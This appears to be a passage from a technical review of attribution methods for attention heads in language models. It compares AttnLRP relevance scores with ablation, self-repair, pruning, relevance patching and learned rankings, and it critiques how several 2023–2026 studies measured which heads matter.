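Retrieval heads should be more active when an answer comes from the passage, so their outputs could reveal its source. For each retrieval head, Kahardipraja and colleagues multiplied its output at the last token by the answer's row in the unembedding matrix, after layer normalisation. They then trained a probe, a simple model fitted to a network's internal values. It had one weight per head, chosen so that the weighted sum was close to 1 for answers from the passage and close to 0 for answers from training.

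To locate the answer in the passage, they combined the heads' attention weights, using the probe's weights and each head's contribution to the answer. They took the token with the highest total as the predicted source, and compared this method with an ordinary AttnLRP map of the input.

| Model | Separating passage from training (AUC) | Source token found with retrieval heads | Source token found with AttnLRP |
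|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 | 94% | 84% | 96% |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the passage scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from training, so guessing would give 50%. AttnLRP located the source token more accurately in all three models, but it needs a backward pass for every answer token. Once fitted, the probe needs only values the model already computes.

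The test conditions were favourable to the probe, however. Every example had a false passage, and both the passage's answer and the correct answer were among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens. In ordinary use, a passage and the model's training often support the same answer. Knowing which one the model relied on would be most useful in those cases, but these results do not show whether the probe can identify it.

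### The pattern across layers

In all three models, most in-context heads were in the middle layers, and parametric heads were in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1, task relevance rose through the early layers and peaked in the middle, while retrieval relevance peaked later. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that early parametric heads add facts to the question's tokens, middle heads interpret the question, and later heads extract the answer.

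Studies using other methods also place retrieval heads in later layers. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) measured the retrieval ability of heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Only a small subset of heads had high scores, most of them in later layers, and the scores hardly changed between documents.

The position of parametric heads is less certain. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) describes earlier work that traced conflicts between a passage and the model's memory to a small set of "memory" and "context" heads. Removing some of these heads changed which source the model relied on. They were all in later layers, whereas LRP found parametric heads in early layers. The two results may be compatible, because the heads that settle a conflict need not be the ones that supply the facts. AttnLRP can also give too little relevance to heads in lower layers that act through several later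 heads, so the number of heads selected from each layer depends partly on the propagation rules.

### Propagating relevance through selected heads only

In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) selected heads first and let only those pass relevance on, rather than using relevance to select heads. They did this to improve maps of the input, assuming that heads with recognisable roles carry the important information and that relevance from other heads is mostly noise.

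They kept positional and syntactic heads, identified with nearly the same tests as Voita and colleagues used, but with a threshold of 80% instead of 90% for positional heads. In each layer, they set the relevance of all other heads to zero and scaled up the relevance of the kept heads to restore the original total.

Suppose a syntactic head has a relevance of 3, a positional head has 1, and the remaining heads have 4 between them. After the others are removed, the formula scales the first two up to 6 and 2. The total is still 8, so conservation holds, but half of the relevance that now reaches the input through these two heads was originally assigned to the removed ones. The formula also counts a head once for every test it passes, so a head that follows two grammatical relations has its relevance doubled before the scaling.

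Song and colleagues compared their method with eight others on five classification datasets and two question-answering datasets, using BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and GPT-2. They report that their method improved results by at least 3.56% on tests that remove the highest-scoring words and measure the drop in the model's confidence, and that it improved precision among the 20 highest-scoring tokens by 33.02% in question answering.

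Song and colleagues removed heads from the explanation but left the model unchanged, so their better maps do not show that the models rely only on the heads they kept. Their propagation rule, taken from Chefer and colleagues, counts only positive contributions and can produce noisy relevance. Leaving out a head could improve the map because the rule assigns that head inaccurate relevance, even if the model relies on it.

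### How many heads are "a few"

The main study by Kahardipraja and colleagues is often the best available evidence that a few heads contribute most of a large language model's output, but its figure of 100 heads is a chosen cutoff, not a measured share of relevance. That cutoff covers 9.8% of the heads in Llama and 14.9% in Gemma, and the study's two lists together label almost 30% of Gemma's heads. The scores also cannot be converted into shares of the logit, because they leave out negative relevance.

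The removal experiments are a better guide, but their results vary by setting. Removing 20 heads lowered recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, and removing 100 lowered it by 44.26% to 68.66%. The other 80 heads therefore added at least 30 points to the loss in the setting where removing the first 20 had the smallest effect, but less than 5 points where it had the largest.

Even in that second setting, the 80 heads may have contributed to the answer in the intact model, since removing more heads can do little further damage once a model has lost the ability to answer. The result shows that 20 heads, about 2% of the total, can be necessary for a task, but not that they are sufficient.

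Some behaviour does not depend on a few heads. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looked for the source of errors in which language models give a mathematical answer the wrong sign. The strongest head had less than 7% of the feed-forward layers' combined effect, and removing it corrected none of the errors. In a Qwen model, switching off all the heads in the studied layer at once also corrected none.

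Several studies from 2026 apply LRP to parts of the model other than heads. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP to measure how much a model relies on images or sound compared with text. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses it to find feed-forward neurons that matter for a particular language. Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy from 37% to 22% on a Vietnamese test and from 46% to 35% on an English test. Like in-context heads, the units with high relevance for one purpose did not serve only that purpose.

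Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring concentration directly. They compute relevance for individual parameters, so that further training can avoid changing the important ones. For each weight matrix, they then calculate what share of the total absolute relevance belongs to the highest-scoring parameters:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ mass ratio}=\frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } |\hat R|}{\text{sum of all } |\hat R|}$$

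In GPT-2, relevance was more concentrated in the later layers, and the size of the increase varied between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, only some of the matrices showed an increase.

For these ratios, Liu and colleagues use the identity rule for softmax, which can make relevance explode. They also take logarithms before computing the ratio, which makes large values look more alike. Two parameters with relevances of 1,000 and 1 get logarithmic scores of about 6.9 and 0.7, so the larger one's share falls from 99.9% to 91%.

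The same ratio would be easy to compute for attention heads, using AttnLRP scores without the logarithm. If the top 20 heads in Llama accounted for 60% of the absolute relevance, "a few heads" would be a fair description. If they accounted for only 10%, the large effects of removing them would need another explanation, such as a chain of steps in which each head is essential but contributes little to the total.

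## Comparing relevance scores with interventions on heads, 2023 to 2026

A chain of essential steps behaves like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Suppose two heads have outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal to 1, and the logit is $h_1\times h_2=1$. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally, giving each head 0.5, but removing either head by setting its output to 0 lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

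Now suppose the logit is $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$, the sum of the two heads' outputs, capped at 1. LRP passes the relevance unchanged through the cap and divides it between the heads in proportion to their outputs, so each head again gets 0.5. But removing either head does not change the logit, because the other head's output is enough to reach the cap.

| Logit | Relevance of each head | Gradient×Input for each head | Loss from removing one head | Loss from removing both |
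|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These two models have the same relevance scores, but removing one head at a time distinguishes them. The resulting drops in the logit are not shares of it, because they add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the capped sum, although the logit is 1 in both.

In this example, Gradient×Input happens to match the drop in the logit from removing one head. With a cap of 1.5, the two would differ, because the gradient would still be 0 but removing one head would lower the logit by 0.5.

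### Compensation after ablation

In the capped sum, the remaining head behaves exactly as before. In a language model, later layers can also change their behaviour when an earlier one stops working. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

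"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measures each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is the layer's output multiplied by the top-ranked token's row in the unembedding matrix. The total effect is the change in that token's logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. McGrath et al. expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output might also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

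Two changes in later layers partly offset the effect of ablating an attention layer. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which tend to lower the logit of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was gone. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

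Whole layers are a coarse unit, so these results do not show how the model responds to losing a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in several model families, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

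Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct logit. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a given token had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation.

Part of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by its spread. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, then for a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to respond,

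$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and increases the loss from the head to 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

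How often the divisor shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, substituting its output on other text shrank the divisor in 91% of cases, and setting the output to zero shrank it in every case. Kahardipraja and colleagues also set heads to zero, but doing so to random heads had little effect, so the change of scale is unlikely to explain their main result.

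### Where relevance and removal should disagree

Both studies compared the effect of ablating a head with its direct effect, which excludes any influence through later layers. Neither computed LRP scores. LRP includes that indirect influence, so it should agree with ablation in some cases where direct effects do not.

Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later feed-forward block takes the head's output as its only input and subtracts 0.7 from the logit. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. LRP assigns the block a relevance of −0.7 and passes it back to the head. The head's total relevance is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same as the drop in the logit when the head is removed.

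Relevance can overstate the effect of removing a head when a later head acts as its backup. Suppose the later head contributes 0.7 if the earlier head fails, and nothing otherwise. In the intact model, the earlier head has a relevance of 1 and the backup has none, but removing the earlier head lowers the output by only 0.3. LRP computes relevance from a single run of the intact model, which doesn't show what the backup would do if the earlier head failed. LRP also doesn't account for the growth of other contributions after normalisation when a head is removed, because its rules hold the divisor constant.

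A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was inactive, and a high relevance score is weak evidence that the model needs the head. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect compensation counts as important. They are less worried about studies that only sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still rank highest even if compensation hides part of their effect. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

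### Measuring heads in groups

Compensation and dependence are both interactions, so measuring them requires changing more than one head. A simple measure for a pair, taken from cooperative game theory (the source of Shapley values), is the logit with both heads present minus the sum of the logits with each present alone. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the capped sum, which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the product, which indicates that the heads depend on each other.

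In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) applied this kind of calculation to BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, using attention patterns instead of the logit. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded the positions where a head put its largest attention weight. The value of a group of heads depends on the entropy of these records, which measures how much they vary between problems. For a pair, the result is mutual information, which measures how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's. Every triple of heads had a negative interaction, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

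A simpler explanation fits the published numbers. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer scored 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 samples can produce. Two heads reach this limit whenever each head's sequence of positions is different for every problem, because one head's sequence then identifies the problem and therefore the other head's sequence. Two heads with unrelated functions would also score 6.215, and three such heads would have a negative interaction, so the results are poor evidence of redundancy.

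The scores were of some use for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When 12% or fewer of the heads were removed, random selection sometimes did better.

A more direct approach is to remove every combination of a small number of heads and measure the output. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) did this for sets of five heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which takes 31 ablations per set. One head dominated the set for arithmetic in Qwen, whereas questions about digits in Llama depended on five heads acting together. The number of heads an ability depends on can therefore differ even between simple tasks with numbers.

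Interactions between smaller units can be harder to separate. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of single neurons cancel out, so causal importance cannot be assigned to groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

### Putting LRP rules into activation patching

LRP can also quickly estimate the effect of an intervention. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses it to approximate activation patching, which normally requires a separate run for every component.

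Their test task is to identify the recipient in a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two names, so its answer is "Tom". Activation patching replaces one component's output on the first prompt with its output on the second, then measures how much the difference between the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" changes.

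An existing shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the component's output by a gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) uses an LRP coefficient instead:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}=(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{orig}})^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n} \qquad\qquad \hat c_{\text{RelP}}=(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{orig}})^\top\rho_n$$

Here $n_{\text{orig}}$ and $n_{\text{patch}}$ are the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit difference. The coefficient $\rho_n$ is relevance per unit of output, so multiplying it by $n_{\text{orig}}$ gives the component's ordinary relevance. The procedure has four steps:

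1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the second prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the original logit difference, using LRP rules, to get $\rho_n$ for every component.
4. Multiply each component's change in output by its coefficient and average over the prompt pairs.

The two estimates differ most clearly in a gated feed-forward block. Suppose the block uses a component's output as both signal and gate, and so squares it. If patching changes the component's output from 3 to 1, the block's output changes from 9 to 1, a true change of −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts −2 × 6 = −12. LRP's equal split halves the gradient to 3 and predicts −6, which is closer.

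The gradient can be more accurate for a smaller change. If the patched value is 2, the true change is −5, while the gradient predicts −6 and the equal split predicts −3. The equal split is exact when the patched value is 0, because it accounts for the whole output rather than small changes around it.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with true activation patching on 100 prompt pairs. The table gives the Pearson correlation, where 1 means the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the true effects.

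| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, gradient | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
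| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

For feed-forward outputs, LRP was better than the gradient in all eight models, usually by a wide margin. For attention outputs, the gradient worked well in six of the eight, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than LRP. In GPT-2 large the gradient failed badly and LRP corrected the failure, while in Qwen2-7B neither method did well. Qwen2-7B is also the only one of the eight that is about as large as the models in which Kahardipraja and colleagues mapped heads.

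These correlations support LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. They provide little evidence about rules for attention, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues passed relevance through attention with ordinary gradients instead of LRP rules. The researchers suggest that better rules for attention might improve the results. The attention scores also appear to describe each layer's combined output, so a good correlation does not show that the method divides a layer's effect correctly among its heads.

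A high correlation can also hide errors in the ranking. If four components have true effects of 10, 1, 2 and 3, and the estimates are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.92 even though the three smaller components are in reverse order. These errors hardly matter for finding the one or two strongest components, but they do matter for choosing the top 40 or 100 heads.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. They compared individual neurons with features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. How concentrated a behaviour seems therefore depends on the units being studied as well as on the model.

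### Pruning by relevance

LRP can also guide pruning, which removes parts that a model can do without. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, used attribution scores to prune image classifiers, including vision Transformers, and adjusted the attribution methods' settings specifically for pruning. They report compressing large networks more than earlier work had, while keeping high accuracy on ImageNet. Transformers seemed to have more spare capacity than convolutional networks.

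*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extended LRP-based pruning to language models. Successful compression is good evidence that parts with low relevance are expendable. It is weaker evidence that the top of the ranking is correct, since a method could put the expendable parts last and still order the others badly.

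*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores each head by the average increase in the task's loss when the model runs without it. In the two toy models, relevance gives every head 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish the capped sum, where either head can be removed alone, from the product, where both are needed. The increase in loss does distinguish them, but it is 0 for each head in the capped sum, and removing both on that basis would lose the whole logit.

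Older results from BERT suggest that the second failure matters in practice. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) ranked heads with a different attribution method, using 200 examples. Pruning by these scores worked much better than pruning by how much accuracy changed when each head was removed, and about as well as pruning by a gradient-based ranking. Michel and colleagues had also found that removing heads one at a time to measure their effect gave a worse pruning order than gradients.

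It also matters which output the scores start from. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that, in models that write out their reasoning before answering, pruning with scores that start from the final-answer token destroyed reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. By the time such a model writes its answer, the reasoning may have made that token nearly certain, which would leave little for an attribution method to measure.

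### Relevance against learned attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components directly instead of calculating it from propagation rules. It gives every component a score that starts at 0. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a weight of 0.8 then outputs 80% of its own value plus 20% of its value on a contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ changes at every step, a single ranking has to work for both small and large sets of components.

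The paper tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 model-task combinations. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values on the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. The learned ranking did significantly better than every other method tested, including AttnLRP, both for components and for the connections between them. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the method scored 5.6 for connections, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

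The size of that lead is hard to interpret. The score is roughly an average over sets of different sizes, and a set that exactly reproduced the full model's logit difference would score 1. A score of 5.6 therefore requires sets with a much larger logit difference than the intact model has. A method can produce such sets by leaving out components that oppose the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a measure of how often the model still prefers the original answer.

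The comparison also favours the learned method because that method's training closely resembles the test. LRP needs no training and can explain one decision on one prompt, whereas a learned ranking describes a whole dataset and does not show what share of a logit each component supplied. The result is still a serious reason not to use AttnLRP to find a small set of components that can perform a task. It matters less for heads than the overall score suggests, because the rankings that Arora and colleagues compared differed mainly on feed-forward blocks.

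### Whether a head's role carries over to other prompts

Finding that a head matters for a task is a step short of finding out what it does. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence for a head's role:

- **Necessity:** removing the head harms the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Repair:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the harm.
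- **Transfer:** moving the output to another prompt makes the model perform the original task there.

Five heads in Qwen seemed to handle adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but moving the output from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338. The head had therefore carried over something general about its prompt rather than an instruction to add. Roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full test, and no head passed it cleanly in any of them.

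The test detected transfer when the target prompt did not specify the task, recovering known function vectors. But it might not detect a head that can override an explicit request, so Quirke does not conclude that such heads are absent.

Kahardipraja and colleagues used AttnLRP to find task heads, then tested them on target prompts that contained no question. The heads therefore only had to supply a missing task, and their high success rate does not show that they could replace a question already in the prompt.

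Successful transfer also does not show that LRP is the best way to find such heads, because Kahardipraja and colleagues compared their task heads only with random ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads by how far their outputs differ from what their average attention to each type of token would produce. The ranking takes one forward pass and no intervention. In tests where models learn a task from examples, the selected heads transferred the task about as well as heads chosen through interventions.

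A head's apparent role can also depend on which other heads an experiment removes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares function-vector heads, which encode a task, with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The two groups of top heads did not overlap in seven of the 12 models. Even so, heads with a high score for one role usually scored fairly high for the other.

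In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from examples little more than removing random heads did, provided the experiment spared the strongest function-vector heads. Without that control, removing induction heads had seemed harmful. In-context learning can also be measured by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

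Some rankings do hold in more than one setting. *Self-Attention Attribution* found that the most important heads in BERT were roughly the same across datasets, and Arora and colleagues found that learned rankings carried over between related tasks. These findings are compatible with the failed transfers, because a head can be important for several tasks without doing the same thing in each.

### The choice of rule and reference point

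The main theoretical objection to LRP is that its scores depend on choices the network does not determine, such as the reference point used to derive a propagation rule.

In the product of two heads, suppose that head 1 outputs 1 on every prompt, while head 2 outputs 1 only on some. It would then be reasonable to use 1 as head 1's reference value, instead of the 0 that gave the equal split. If head 2's reference value stays at 0, the Shapley calculation gives head 2 all of the relevance, even though the model and its answer haven't changed.

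An impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, cited by Arora and colleagues, shows that conservation alone cannot make relevance scores reliable guides to interventions. The theorem applies to methods whose scores always add up to the output and combine linearly when models are added together. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input. The theorem does not automatically cover every version of LRP. In AttnLRP, for example, the softmax absorbs some relevance, so the scores need not add up to the output.

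Interventions also require choosing a reference point. In the example, setting head 1's output to zero removes the whole logit, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. In an ablation study, however, researchers can state what they substituted, and the result then shows how the model behaves after that change. In LRP, the reference point is built into the rules and may differ from one operation to the next.

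Researchers who use LRP have two answers to the objection. The first is that the rules correct known faults, so they are not arbitrary. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe choosing rules to conserve relevance, reduce noise and make explanations sparser. Without the normalisation rule, for example, nearly all the relevance can disappear. These aims narrow the choice but still leave several acceptable rules for a product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the need to choose rules for each model as a limitation.

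Researchers can also choose the LRP rules that work best in experiments. Achtibat and colleagues tuned γ this way for image models, and Hatefi and colleagues tuned their attribution settings for pruning. This is a better defence of the rules because experiments can contradict it, but it makes the intervention the standard and LRP an estimate of it that takes less computation. Researchers also have to repeat the experiments for each kind of model, because AttnLRP did better than the constant-attention rule in Llama but worse in GPT-2.
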